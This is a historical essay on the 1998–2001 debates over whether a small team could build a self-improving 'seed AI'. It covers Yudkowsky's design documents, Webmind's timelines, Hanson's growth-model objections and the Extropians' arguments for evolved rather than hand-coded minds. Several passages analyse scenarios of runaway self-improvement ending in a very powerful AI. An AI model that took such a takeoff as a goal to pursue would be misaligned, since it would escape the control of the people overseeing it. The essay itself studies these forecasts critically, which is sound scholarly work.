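# How Contemporaries Judged Claims That a Small Team Could Build Self-Improving AI, 1998 to 2001

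## What was claimed, and who claimed it

Between 1998 and 2001 a few people outside mainstream research proposed to write a computer program with general intelligence, meaning the ability to learn and solve problems across many fields, as people do. The AI programs of the time each did one specialised task, such as playing chess or recognising speech. The proposers thought a small group could write a general program within years, and some expected it to keep improving itself until it surpassed human ability. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had used the term "the Singularity" for the change he expected greater-than-human intelligence to bring, and people who set out to bring it about called themselves Singularitarians.

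The best-documented efforts were those of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Ben Goertzel. Yudkowsky published design documents on the web, the first four days before his nineteenth birthday, but had no finished program. Goertzel had written a book, *The Structure of Intelligence*, and founded Webmind Inc., a software company with staff in New York and Belo Horizonte, Brazil.

Most of the public argument took place by email, and most of the open criticism of Yudkowsky's ideas appeared on the Extropians list, a forum for transhumanists, who hoped to use technology to overcome human biological limits. In February 2000 Yudkowsky started another list for advanced discussion of the Singularity. He called it SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", the top of his scale of how unsettling an idea about the future is. On 27 July 2000 he, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial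 Intelligence, a nonprofit. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its official mission was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", where "Friendly" meant benevolent towards people.

### A design on paper and a company with code

Yudkowsky wanted to build what he called a seed AI. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) described a program that starts out less intelligent than a human but can redesign itself to become more intelligent, then use the added intelligence to redesign itself again, and so on past the human level. This process is called recursive self-improvement. A seed AI could begin with modest abilities in most fields as long as it understood programs, including its own.

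Yudkowsky compared a human programmer to a blind painter, because people have a visual cortex but no equivalent for code. A seed AI would have a "codic cortex", a module that would let it perceive code as directly as people see shapes. Other modules, which he called domdules, would each handle one field, and a common model of the world would connect them. When a correspondent, Emlyn O'Regan, asked whether the AI would grow up in a simulated two- or three-dimensional space, Yudkowsky (1999) replied in *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept* that it would need no artificial environment, because code was already a richer one than any human had seen.

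Seed AI was hand-built in the sense that programmers would design and code the mind's starting structure, whereas other approaches left evolution or learning from data to produce the structure. The *Plan* said this would take "a tremendous amount of original, brilliant coding and architectural design". Yudkowsky rejected the view, which he attributed to most earlier schools of AI, that a few simple principles would suffice with enough hardware or knowledge.

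Yudkowsky (1998) set out the design in *Coding a Transhuman AI* (CaTAI). On 7 September 1998 he announced that it was "about halfway complete at 210K", or 210 kilobytes of text. He posted this temporary version for an online colloquium on the Singularity and gave it several joking alternative titles, including "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps" ("Power" is Vinge's word for a superintelligence). A year later the document had grown to 343K.

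Yudkowsky then started afresh. He released version 2.0a, at 180K, on 18 May 2000, hurrying to have it ready for a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with nanotechnology. Yudkowsky (2000) wrote in *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." His notice to Foresight was more sober. In it, according to the Foresight Institute's *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, he offered a discussion of how to build a general intelligence and defined a seed AI as one that can understand and rewrite its own source code. Version 2.2 followed that September. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, quotes its description as "the first serious attempt to design an AI" that could become smarter than human. By June 2001 the theory was titled *General Intelligence and Seed AI*.

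Before 2002, people could judge Yudkowsky's proposal only by reading it, because none of these versions had led to a seed AI that could be run. O'Regan had also asked, in June 1999, whether construction had begun. Yudkowsky answered that he needed massive hardware pooled over the Internet, volunteers able to write a new kind of software, and a community willing to do it. Meanwhile, he was designing a programming language for such software. The Institute did not formally launch work on that language, Flare, until July 2001. A few months earlier, on gaining charitable status, it had described its current work as analyzing seed AI, benevolent goal systems and the Singularity, according to the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*.

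Webmind had customers and running code, whether or not the code was evidence of progress toward general intelligence. By the spring of 2001, when the company announced that bankruptcy was extremely likely, Goertzel's research division had spent three years on a program called the Webmind AI Engine. The company intended the complete engine to "display true human-level intelligence". The incomplete engine already supplied rules that a search product and a document classifier used to index text. Another product, the Market Predictor, forecast currencies and daily market indices partly from concepts it extracted from the news, and a small hedge fund traded on the forecasts. In the 2001 announcement, Webmind promised a human-level mind but did not mention a program that would rewrite itself and surpass that level.

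### Dates, budgets and staff

In *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (Yudkowsky, March 1999), Yudkowsky gave 2020 as his most realistic date for a seed AI to pass far beyond human ability. His most optimistic date for Elisson, his name for the finished seed AI, was 2006. He also expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015 and thought one possible from 2003.

Yudkowsky was in a hurry because he believed that machines able to build with single atoms would soon yield weapons capable of ending all life, and that only a greater-than-human intelligence could reliably prevent their use in a war. AI therefore had to come first. The *Plan* set a target of 2010, "with 2005 being preferable", and Yudkowsky stated there that this was a deadline, not the most likely date. For AI without any special effort, he kept his estimate of 2020. He marked that date "CRNS", for Current Rate No Singularity, meaning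 the year a technology would arrive if progress continued at its present pace.

Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Singularity?*, was less guarded, writing that AI researchers would take until 2020 to "think their way out of a cardboard box if I'm not running things" and that he would like to have the work done by 2005. Six months earlier he had given 2020 as the realistic date for seed AI without any such condition, so a critic could fairly complain that its meaning had changed. But 2005 and 2010 were dates he hoped to bring about, and a critic who refuted them as neutral forecasts would have misread him. In October 1999 he put his hopes into a short scenario, *The next 100 months* (Yudkowsky, 1999), in which little happens until July 2007, when the Singularity Institute, which did not yet exist, tests an AI on the spare processing power of the world's computers.

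The *Plan*, which Yudkowsky announced on the Extropians list on 1 January 2000, estimated what the project would cost at different scales. Legal work for a bare nonprofit would cost between $1,000 and $12,000. About $100,000 would start development, with $300,000 in reserve so that the project could last at least three years. With hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, the Institute could employ two full-time developers, including Yudkowsky. Around $10 million would pay for whole development teams, professional writers and a recruiter of volunteers. With $100 million to $1 billion, the Institute "should definitely be able to make it to the Singularity", perhaps ahead of the nanotechnology deadline. Yudkowsky called these figures guesses, uncertain even in their order of magnitude. His main comparison was the Foresight Institute, which had spent $404,000 in 1997.

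The original *Plan* proposed that an industry, rather than a small team alone, should develop the AI. "A true mind is simply too complex to be developed by any one project," Yudkowsky wrote, at least with a realistic level of funding. He proposed publishing the core of the system as open-source software, which anyone may use and alter. Companies would adopt the early versions as programming tools because they would make software cheaper to write and debug, and the companies' improvements would go back into the project. He thought two full-time programmers were unlikely to reach the goal. Elsewhere in the document he allowed that a couple of dozen people could probably do it given unlimited time, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that a mind is too complex for any one project.

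Within nine months he had changed his mind. On 1 September 2000, according to Timelines, he marked large parts of the *Plan* obsolete. In a note at the top, he explained that an AI industry might be unnecessary, that the Institute no longer planned to work in the open, and that a private research team would design the seed AI in three stages. He credited the change to a better understanding of seed AI, set out in the second version of CaTAI, which "may make it possible" to do the job with fewer resources. The old strategy would remain as a fallback. Here he made the small-team claim in full, but he supported the change only with theory and had produced no experiment or prototype in the meantime.

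In 2001 the Institute forecast, as Garfinkel quotes it, that its final-stage AI would pass the human level "sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". Webmind's date was closer and easier to check, since the company had scheduled the AI Engine for completion in mid-2002. Webmind's notice gives no research budget, but it reports that more than thirty engineers in Brazil and a handful of people in New York were still at work as the company neared bankruptcy.

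| When stated | Source | Event forecast or aimed at | Date given | Resources named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1999 | Yudkowsky | Seed AI passes far beyond human ability | 2020 realistic; 2006 most optimistic | None |
| September 1999 | Yudkowsky | AI | 2020 without him; 2005 as his wish | None |
| October 1999 | Yudkowsky | Singularity Institute tests an AI | July 2007 (hoped for) | The world's spare computing power |
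| January 2000 | Yudkowsky | Completed seed AI | Target 2010; 2005 preferred | $100,000 to start; $100 million to $1 billion to be confident; an open-source industry |
| September 2000 | Yudkowsky, revised note | Seed AI in three stages | No new date | A private research team; fewer resources than before |
| 2001 | Singularity Institute, in Garfinkel | Final-stage AI passes human level | 2005 to 2020, probably 2008 or 2010 | The Institute's own small team |
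| Spring 2001 | Webmind | AI Engine complete, with human-level intelligence | Mid-2002 | Three years' work done; over 30 engineers in Brazil and a few staff in New York remaining |

### Three claims, often judged as one

Proposals of this kind contain three claims, and a person can accept some and reject others. The possibility claim is that people can build human-level AI. The small-team claim is that a few people could write it soon. The rapid-improvement claim is that such a program would then raise its own intelligence far above the human level in a short time. Someone might believe that human-level AI is possible but will take thousands of researchers a century. Someone else might believe that Webmind would finish its engine on schedule, but that the engine would then stay about as clever as its makers.

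Critics did not always say which claim they were rejecting. In the March 1999 exchange, Lyle Burkhead, a member of the Extropians list, dismissed Yudkowsky's dates for seed AI and nanotechnological war along with another member's proposal to escape to Mars: "You guys are as far out of touch with reality as the Scientologists." Yudkowsky agreed with him about Mars. He defended his own dates only by arguing that people should take the destruction of the Earth seriously as a possibility, which was no reason to expect AI by 2020 or any other year.

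Builders also differed in how much they claimed. In its notice, Webmind made the possibility claim and the small-team claim but left out rapid improvement. *Essentials of general intelligence*, an undated essay by Peter Voss, who was building his own prototype, is much the same. Voss argued that, given the right design, existing hardware and software were adequate for a practical system with general intelligence. His system would also improve its own cognitive ability, but through "self-directed learning", and the essay deals mainly with cognition at roughly the level of an animal, so a reader could find his claims credible and still think seed AI absurd.

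Some people on the Extropians list did not object to AI as such but disputed that it would improve rapidly. In a 1998 exchange titled *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, one of Yudkowsky's opponents agreed that history gives reason to expect faster growth in the future, but denied that this lent much support to "AI gods in a few weeks".

Max More, a philosopher and a leading Extropian, distinguished the claims most clearly. He had no doubt that human-level AI would eventually arrive, but he doubted that it would lead immediately to drastically greater intelligence. He noticed that most people who heard Vinge's idea instead doubted human-level AI and did not question the jump beyond it. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, called More's objection the best anyone had raised, and CaTAI grew out of his attempt to answer it. He argued that a self-improving program would probably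 get stuck before it reached the human level, when it had to understand its own architecture, and that once past this obstacle it would "go all the way". He called the idea that no later obstacle would stop it "just a guess", and he conceded more than once that More could be right. He was surer three years later, when Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, described an "ultrarapid takeoff" ending in an extremely powerful AI as the most likely course of events.

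## The theoretical argument over runaway self-improvement

The claim that a self-improving program would race past human ability received its closest public examination in September 1998, when the first version of CaTAI was still half written. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Robin Hanson, then an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, describes inviting 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, including More and Yudkowsky. Vinge replied, and for two weeks anyone could join a debate on the Extropians list. Hanson and Yudkowsky were still arguing a week after the official close on 20 September.

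### Vinge's timing and More's doubts

Hanson (1998) thought the real disagreement was about timing. He wrote in *Singularity: Clarifying Timing Claims* that most thoughtful people would accept that machines may surpass people within a billion years and make a world that is hard to imagine now. Vinge expected machines to surpass people within decades and transform the world within a few years after that.

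Vinge expected a fast transition by analogy with the past. Natural selection can test a design only by letting real animals live or die, whereas people can imagine the consequences of an action and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that computers would run such simulations faster still, and that progress would leap ahead again. In his reply to More, he referred back to this argument for a "superfast" transition, and added that a slow one "would be ever so much safer, and I hope for one".

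Hanson read the analogy as a claim that progress speeds up when the processors doing the thinking get faster. He objected that progress had accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster in the twentieth century without much effect on economic growth. Both facts count against any simple link between processor speed and growth, but the evidence from computers is weaker because, as Hal Finney answered on the list, computers may still have been doing too little of the world's thinking to make a difference.

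Vinge did not press the point. In mid-September he ranked a very fast transition as the most likely outcome, though he called it foolish to bet. He ranked second the possibility that no Singularity would occur because people never learn to manage complex software. He had already sketched such a failure for More under the name "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Moore's law is the observation that the density of components on a chip, and with it computing power, doubles every couple of years. In the sketch, which Vinge did not claim was true, the maximum effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the hardware's effectiveness, so each doubling of the hardware's effectiveness adds the same fixed amount to the software's. Hanson had hoped for an analysis he could test, and concluded that Vinge was unwilling to defend his opinions about how fast the transition would be.

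More doubted, for several reasons, that superintelligence would quickly follow human-level AI. Faster hardware would make a human-level mind think faster, but Vinge himself had observed that a dog that thought very fast still could not play chess. Cognitive scientists had not used their own human-level intelligence to make people smarter, so More questioned whether an AI at the same level would do better. A fast mind would also have to wait for experiments to finish, and would need money and the cooperation of slower people and companies. More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", in which enormous improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

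His point about waiting applies mainly to how quickly an AI could change the world. It applies less to a program rewriting its own code, which doesn't require a factory. The comparison with cognitive scientists is more relevant, but those scientists could not edit a brain, while a program can read and change its own source code.

Yudkowsky based his answer on that difference. In *Human AI to superhuman* (Yudkowsky, 1998), he argued that the brain improves its own workings only within an architecture laid down by the genes, so the long stability of human intelligence doesn't show how a mind that can alter its architecture would develop. He added that a program with every human ability would be well beyond human, because it would also have the speed of ordinary software. He conceded that all people have roughly the same intelligence, and that this level might be a bottleneck for minds in general.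 He wrote that a seed AI could get stuck there for years but would eventually break through: "I think ten years is the upper limit." This was an opinion rather than a forecast, which would have required him to know how much each improvement would help with the next.

### The engineer who makes himself smarter

Hanson wrote in his comment on Vinge that some people imagine an engineer whose task is to redesign himself to be 1% smarter, and assume that the task stays equally hard as he improves.

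Let the first step take time T. After it the engineer works 1% faster, so the next step takes T/1.01, the one after that T/1.01², and so on. The total for infinitely many steps is

T × (1 + 1/1.01 + 1/1.01² + …) = T ÷ (1 − 1/1.01) = 101T.

If T is a week, the engineer becomes infinitely smart in just under two years. This result follows entirely from the assumption that the steps do not get harder, not from any brilliant discovery.

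If each step is instead 1% harder than the last, the added difficulty exactly cancels the added intelligence. Every step then takes T, and the engineer's intelligence grows exponentially at a steady 1% per T. If each step is 2% harder, it takes about 1% longer than the one before, and his growth slows. The table gives the time he needs to reach two, four and eight times his original intelligence, rounded to the nearest T.

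| Rise in difficulty per step | Twice as smart | Four times | Eight times | Course of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51T | 76T | 88T | Infinite at 101T |
| 1% | 70T | 139T | 209T | Steady doubling |
| 2% | 100T | 298T | 691T | Close to a straight line; each doubling takes about twice as long |

The rows start with similar figures. Someone who watched the engineer until he was twice as smart might have trouble telling which row he was in, although one row ends in infinity and another in a crawl. Nobody knew how much the difficulty would rise at each step for a seed AI, or whether that rise would stay constant.

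In a web essay called *Staring into the Singularity*, Yudkowsky supposed that researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, and that human-equivalent computers then take over the research. The next doubling takes them two subjective years, or one calendar year, and the one after that takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, at which point computing power is infinite. Hanson objected that the number of people had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in the doubling time, and that nobody would expect twice as many chip researchers to halve the doubling time. Yudkowsky agreed that the essay proved little and said he had meant it to illustrate positive feedback. He called the argument from Moore's law "specious" unless it came from someone who could explain how engineers would reach each new level.

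Hanson thought improvements would get harder because anyone sensible makes the easiest ones first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, and the gain from further schooling eventually shrinks. Factory workers get faster with practice, but by less and less. Average IQ scores had risen through the twentieth century (the Flynn effect), but at a steady rate. Computers had made engineers far more capable without speeding up Moore's law: "While engineers got smarter, their design tasks got harder."

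The Flynn effect shows little about a program that edits itself, because each gain in scores contributed only weakly to the next. People with higher scores might have found better ways to teach, and so raised the next generation's scores faster, but most of them did not work on the problem and none could alter the design of a brain.

Chip design is a better comparison, because engineers do use each generation of computers to design the next. That loop had run for decades at about the same doubling time, as in the middle row of the table, but people remained part of it. Suppose software does nine-tenths of a design job instantly while the engineers need as long as ever for the remaining tenth. The job then goes ten times as fast, and better software cannot speed it up further. A program that did all the work on itself would not have this limit, so Moore's law is poor evidence that a seed AI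 would level off. It does give good reason to think that feedback can go on for a long time without an explosion, so it was up to Yudkowsky to explain why his case would differ.

In a message of 8 September, Hanson drew two further lessons from the history of intelligence. The first was that growth is social, because the whole world economy improves together and no one creature improves itself alone. The second was that big, easy improvements are very rare, so most growth is an accumulation of small ones. He asked why an isolated seed AI would find a long run of big, easy improvements in its own design.

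### Few big insights or many small ones

Yudkowsky disputed the history, describing AI research as "a few big wins in a vast wasteland of useless failures". The big wins he named were the speech-understanding system Hearsay II, David Marr's theory of vision, neural networks, the analogy-making program Copycat, and EURISKO, a program that searched for useful rules of thumb, including rules for finding more rules. He believed that a breakthrough allows a series of gains until the next bottleneck. He thought evolution had worked the same way, and cited the sudden rise of the Cro-Magnons, early modern humans in Europe.

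Hanson (1998) replied in *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* that if a half-dozen insights accounted for most of the progress in AI, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Because programmers need years of reading and experience, he argued, much of what they know must consist of small insights. In response, Yudkowsky stated the central idea of general relativity in two sentences and pointed out that it takes years to understand. He then gave a one-line principle for each of his five systems.

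The test is too strict, since by the same reasoning physics would have no big insights either. But Yudkowsky conceded in his answer that a big insight rests on a structure made up largely of small ones. This mattered to his project because a programmer who builds a mind by hand has to supply that structure as well. His examples also came from separate specialities, and none was a system with general intelligence. The two men disagreed about what Douglas Lenat, who had gone on to collect common-sense knowledge for Cyc, had learned from his program EURISKO.

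Evidence from biology did not settle the argument either. Yudkowsky cited a news report on the evolutionary biologist Allen Orr's theory that adaptation requires a few major mutations and many minor ones. Hanson (1998) obtained the paper and found a mathematical model of a population adapting to an environment whose demands change suddenly and then stay fixed. The model therefore assumed the pattern of long stability and sudden change that Yudkowsky wanted to support. In the model, the steps are large at first and get smaller as the population nears its optimum. Hanson said AI looked similar to him, since researchers had found the big ideas early and fewer of them as time went on. Yudkowsky could still reply that AI was nowhere near its optimum, and Orr's model could not be used to check this.

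Another member of the list, John Clark, asked what would happen if AI needed a billion small insights but the rate of discovery increased astronomically. Hanson's engineer gains only 1% at each step, yet he becomes infinitely smart if the steps stay equally hard. Conversely, a handful of great breakthroughs could be centuries apart. The size of the steps therefore doesn't decide whether growth runs away. It matters more to the small-team claim, since a few people may find a few big ideas but can hardly work out a billion small ones. In 1998 Yudkowsky himself considered seed AI within reach, but he wrote that it would take a "Manhattan Project", so he was not relying on a tiny group.

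### The equation y' = P(y)

Yudkowsky's more basic objection was that none of Hanson's examples involved a mind redesigning itself. He described human intelligence as "A" being optimised by "B", where B is evolution. A seed AI would be "C" being optimised by "C", and he expected it to follow a quite different course. Hanson answered that human cultures change themselves by choosing what adults teach the young, and wrote that they are as "self-enhancing" as anyone could like.

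He was right that culture feeds on itself, though it changes what people know and how they cooperate, not the structure of the brain. Yudkowsky had found a real difference between a seed AI and everything on Hanson's list. That structural difference is a reason to expect a different growth curve, but by itself it doesn't show which curve to expect.

He expressed the difference in two formulas, in which y is the level of progress, y' is the rate at which it rises, and P is some rule that sets the rate. When evolution drives the growth of intelligence, the pace depends on something outside the mind, which he wrote as y' = P(evolution). In a seed AI, the pace would depend on the level the AI had already reached, which he wrote as y' = P(y).

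Yudkowsky's equation is compatible with almost any pattern of growth, and every row of the table is an instance of it. If P(y) is proportional to y², y becomes infinite in a finite time, as it does for the engineer whose steps never get harder. If P(y) is proportional to y, growth is exponential, and if P(y) is constant, y rises in a straight line.

He wrote that he "would bet all my worldly possessions" against the AI's following it, and that it was "just an analogy showing the flaws of other analogies". The analogy partly succeeds. If a system's pace depends on its own level, nobody can predict its future from a system whose pace is set from outside. This rules out comparisons with biological evolution, but not with chip design or economic growth, in which progress already feeds back into itself.

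Two weeks later, Yudkowsky (1998) used the same mathematics to make a stronger claim. He wrote in *AI big wins* that for any reasonable function f, the equation y' = f(y) gives a curve that is "either flat or sharp". This is wrong as stated, because y' = y gives ordinary exponential growth. He used that equation himself in the next paragraph to describe technological progress at constant human intelligence. If technology also raised intelligence, he continued, a more realistic model would be t' = e^t, where t is the level of technology. If t starts at 0, it reaches infinity after one unit of time.

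The timing of the explosion depends on the length of that unit. Hanson wrote the equation with adjustable constants, t' = ae^{b(t+c)}, and pointed out that substantial growth could still take centuries. With b = 1 and c = 0, for example, the explosion comes after 1/a units of time, so dividing a by 1,000 makes the wait 1,000 times longer. Yudkowsky agreed within a day that his own equation was "just as worthless" as the argument from Moore's law. Hanson complained that Yudkowsky kept offering simple models and then withdrawing them. He wrote that many systems have feedback without explosive growth, and asked why a seed AI would resemble the rare ones that explode.

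### Whether ability outruns difficulty

In late September, Hanson pressed Yudkowsky to state the argument without analogies. Hanson (1998) wrote in *AI big wins* that people had long lived with positive feedback and had long been able to modify AI designs, so neither fact obviously implied a break with history. Yudkowsky replied that an AI's course depends on its power (raw computing speed), its optimisation (the speed and compactness of its code) and its intelligence (what it can do with code). With the hardware fixed, he argued, the course depends on whether better code frees enough power to raise intelligence, and whether the added intelligence can in turn produce better code.

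Hanson translated this into equations. An AI that worked only on its intelligence, I, would improve at the rate I' = C(P, O, I), where P is power, O is optimisation and C is an unknown function. Similar functions, A and B, described its work on power and on optimisation. Yudkowsky answered, "Exactly." He held P and O constant for simplicity and treated the improvement of I as a series of rounds, in which the AI uses the intelligence gained in each round to make the next gain. The AI has hit a bottleneck if the gains add up to little, and has broken through if they add up to a great deal.

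A simple series shows why Yudkowsky expected self-improvement either to die out or to run away. Suppose the first round yields a gain of 1. If each later round yields half as much as the one before, the gains total 2 and the process dies out. If each yields 90% as much, the total is 10. If each yields at least as much, the total has no limit. There is a threshold, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and a small change in the design can carry a program across it. This was the soundest part of Yudkowsky's case, but the series doesn't show how long each round takes. Even in a process that never dies out, a round may take an hour or a decade, and the rounds may grow longer as the problems get harder.

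Yudkowsky tried to show how fast self-improvement would go with an argument from coincidence. Computers and brains run at very different speeds, so an AI's progress during a burst of self-improvement would probably look either vertical or flat to the people watching. He thought it would be "a remarkable coincidence" if the burst went at just the pace that people would see as slow and steady. This argument has some force if the AI does all the work, but less if people must design tests, find faults and buy computers between rounds, and Yudkowsky himself expected programmers to do a good deal of this before the breakthrough.

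Hanson asked why it was more realistic to assume that C rises more and more steeply as intelligence increases than to assume that it rises less and less steeply. Under the first assumption, growth is faster than exponential, although it may still be very slow for a long time. Under the second, growth is slower than exponential.

Hanson then gave the example of an AI with a list of ideas for improving itself, each of which either fails or makes it 10% better. As the AI improves, it can evaluate and carry out any one idea more quickly. But it tries the most promising ideas first, so it must go through more and more of them to find one that succeeds, and each takes more work. Why, he asked, "should AI abilities get better faster than the problems get harder?"

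"Now _that's_ the kind of argument I wanted to hear!" Yudkowsky replied, though Hanson pointed out that he had already made it in his first comment on Vinge. Yudkowsky accepted the argument for an AI at a fixed level of intelligence, which would have a spurt of ideas and then slow down. Further progress, he said, depended on whether the spurt carried the AI to a new level. He compared the AI to a climber on a ladder whose arms grow longer with each rung. The climber gets to the top if the next rung is always within reach, and otherwise hangs there until a human gives a boost. He argued that human science seems steady because it mixes ordinary researchers with an occasional genius. An AI would be more like a society made up entirely of Newtons, which stays at one level until all its members become Einsteins together.

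The ladder clearly illustrates a threshold, but Yudkowsky had no measurement of the gaps between the rungs. Hanson observed that changes of architecture also vary in promise and difficulty, so a programmer will try the best ones first. Yudkowsky answered that he meant changes the AI would make to itself. He argued that each time it became smarter it could write a new list, and that this interaction between list and thinker had "the potential to result in explosive growth". Hanson agreed that the AI could write new lists, but he wrote on 28 September that scientists and companies also think of new ideas as they learn, and that this had rarely led to growth faster than exponential. He asked again for arguments that a seed AI should be different.

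Yudkowsky's confidence came from his design. When asked which of ten processes, from the growth of cities to progress in AI research, he would accept as relevant comparisons, he answered, "None, of course." He had written CaTAI, so he saw no need for analogies. He said his theory was advanced enough "to disprove, but not to prove".

A design on paper can expose a hidden assumption in someone else's forecast, such as More's assumption that an AI would be no better placed than a cognitive scientist to improve a mind. It can also support conditional claims, for instance that a program that understands its own architecture could change parts of itself that people cannot change in themselves. But it cannot establish the value of C, which depends on how well the parts work when they run and how hard the later improvements prove to be. Yudkowsky reasonably insisted that nobody could properly debate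 a seed AI without a specific architecture. His own was only partly described and had not been tested, yet he called a slow, humanly understandable transition "impossible".

Hanson was more careful about what he had established. In the abstract of his paper *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (June 1998), given in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*, he suggested that the world economy might move to a much faster mode of growth in about a century and a half if historical trends continued. About seed AI, he told Yudkowsky on 25 September, "I'm not saying your claim is false"; his complaint was that he had not seen a coherent argument for it. He had looked for one, and when Yudkowsky asked how much of the long CaTAI document he had read, he said he had read all of it.

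## Objections that a mind cannot be written by hand

Hanson's doubts were about what a seed AI would do once it was running. Between 1999 and 2001, other members of the Extropians list doubted that programmers could write one by hand. Most of them expected AI to arrive by some other route, so they did not dispute that it was possible.

### "Coding it all by hand, never"

The bluntest critic was Eugene Leitl, a frequent contributor who wrote from Munich. In September 1999 he answered Billy Brown, another member, who expected AI to progress slowly if a mind needed data structures too opaque for people to follow. If a mind could consist of comprehensible code, Brown thought, an AI could understand itself and would improve very fast. Leitl replied, "Human-coded AI will never become relevant." He didn't consider opacity an obstacle, since minds had evolved without anyone understanding how they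 worked. He thought AI would be comparatively easy, given the right hardware, as long as nobody tried to design it.

Leitl favoured artificial life, or ALife, in which researchers set up a population of simple programs and let intelligence emerge through variation and selection. In May 2000, in the list's discussion of CaTAI 2.0a, he argued that evolution was the only method known to work, because it had produced humans. He expected anyone trying to copy the brain's design to struggle, since the brain had evolved under no pressure to be understandable. He also suspected that the brain runs an evolutionary algorithm close to its lowest level.

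Evolution produced intelligence, which is good evidence that minds can arise without a designer. But it took billions of years, and nobody had repeated it on a computer, so its success gives little reason to think a laboratory could evolve a mind soon.

Leitl admitted that he had not yet read the new CaTAI but said he would after a deadline. His objection applied to any hand-built AI, so he could make it without the details, but he could not know how much room the design left for evolutionary methods. Brown pointed out the next day that a seed AI's programming tools could include a system for evolving software components. CaTAI 2.2, in a passage that a later critic quoted, called for replacing the work of evolution with the AI's own adjustments and deliberate decisions.

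### Thompson's tone detector

Leitl's practical evidence came from circuits evolved on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic cells and connections can be reset by software. Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex produced the best-known example. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson 1996), he set out to evolve a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, with a steady output of 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

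Thompson wanted a chip to distinguish between tones. An engineer with a clock to time the signal would find this trivial, but Thompson allowed no clock and no components outside the chip. He used 100 cells, each of which responded in a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones, and many people thought it could not work.

A string of 1,800 bits specified what every cell did and where it sent its output. Thompson started with 50 random strings. A desktop computer loaded each one into the chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored it by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The other 49 strings in the new generation were offspring of parents chosen by rank. They often combined material from two parents and had an average of 2.7 random mutations. Each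 test took five seconds, and the run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

None of the first 50 circuits showed any ability at the task. By generation 220 the best one was mostly copying its input to its output, and by generation 3,500 its behaviour looked perfect on an oscilloscope, apart from rare spikes that disappeared around generation 4,100. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson held them at a fixed value. He suggested that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

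The experiment supports Leitl on one point. Blind search found a compact, working design that no engineer would have drawn. The design exploited physical effects that engineers normally try to exclude. Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that a human designer would have needed much more silicon, though he conceded that a genius might prove him wrong. Gilster (2001) was less careful in *Computers that improve themselves*, a newspaper column that Leitl forwarded to the list in April 2001. The column described chips that redesign themselves, although a separate computer had run the search and Thompson had chosen the goal and the scoring.

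The circuit was also fragile. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C in which it had evolved, but made errors when the chip was hotter or colder. When Thompson loaded the final population into another part of the same chip, the score of the circuit that had been best fell by about 7%. Another circuit in the population was almost perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. In May 2001 Damien Sullivan, a list member, asked whether anyone had repeated the experiment under varying conditions. Leitl did not remember hearing of a result, and said temperature should have been part of the test. Thompson had already proposed such a test in his paper, using about ten chips held at different temperatures.

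Scoring was a more serious difficulty for anyone hoping to evolve a mind. Thompson's earlier attempts had failed when he checked only whether the output was a logical 0 or 1. The search needed a score that rewarded very small improvements, and measuring voltage provided one. Nobody had a comparable score for general intelligence, and Leitl conceded in his May 2000 message that evolved circuits did not yet scale to highly complex tasks.

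### Evolving the mutations

Leitl's remedy was to evolve the mutation rule as well. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm alters its candidates by a fixed rule, such as flipping bits at random, and most random changes to a computer program break it. Leitl proposed starting with a population of small machine-code programs that altered other programs. They would run inside a simulated computer, where a crash would do no harm. The experimenter would discard any that ran out of time or reached outside their allotted memory, and let the survivors alter one another. If this produced a rule that changed programs without breaking them, later evolution on the same hardware would go much more smoothly. The search would have to start again for each new kind of hardware.

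Matt Gingell, who had worked a little on computer models of language learning, explained the appeal of evolving a mind with an example based on the biologist Richard Dawkins. If separate genes control the length of an animal's two legs, a mutation in one leaves it walking in circles, but if one gene controls both, the same mutation may be useful. A good encoding therefore makes helpful mutations more common. Gingell concluded, "Screw doing it by hand," and saw no reason not to evolve the rules for evolving the rules as well.

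Anders Sandberg, who built neural-network models of memory, had tried something similar and found it slow. He calculated that if N mutation rules are each applied to a population of M candidates, and each candidate needs k tests to average out luck, every generation of rules requires kNM tests. With 50 rules, 50 candidates and 10 tests each, the total is 25,000. At Thompson's five seconds per test, one generation would take about 35 hours, and 5,000 generations would take about 20 years.

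Leitl's answer was to use clusters of computers and evolvable hardware. These would shorten the wait, and many tasks can be tested faster than slow audio tones, but faster machines do not provide a way to score the results. Dan Fabulich, who defended Yudkowsky's design in the thread, observed that the only way to judge a general rule of thumb is to use it many times and see the results. He asked how many operations a computer would need to evaluate "Honesty is the best policy".

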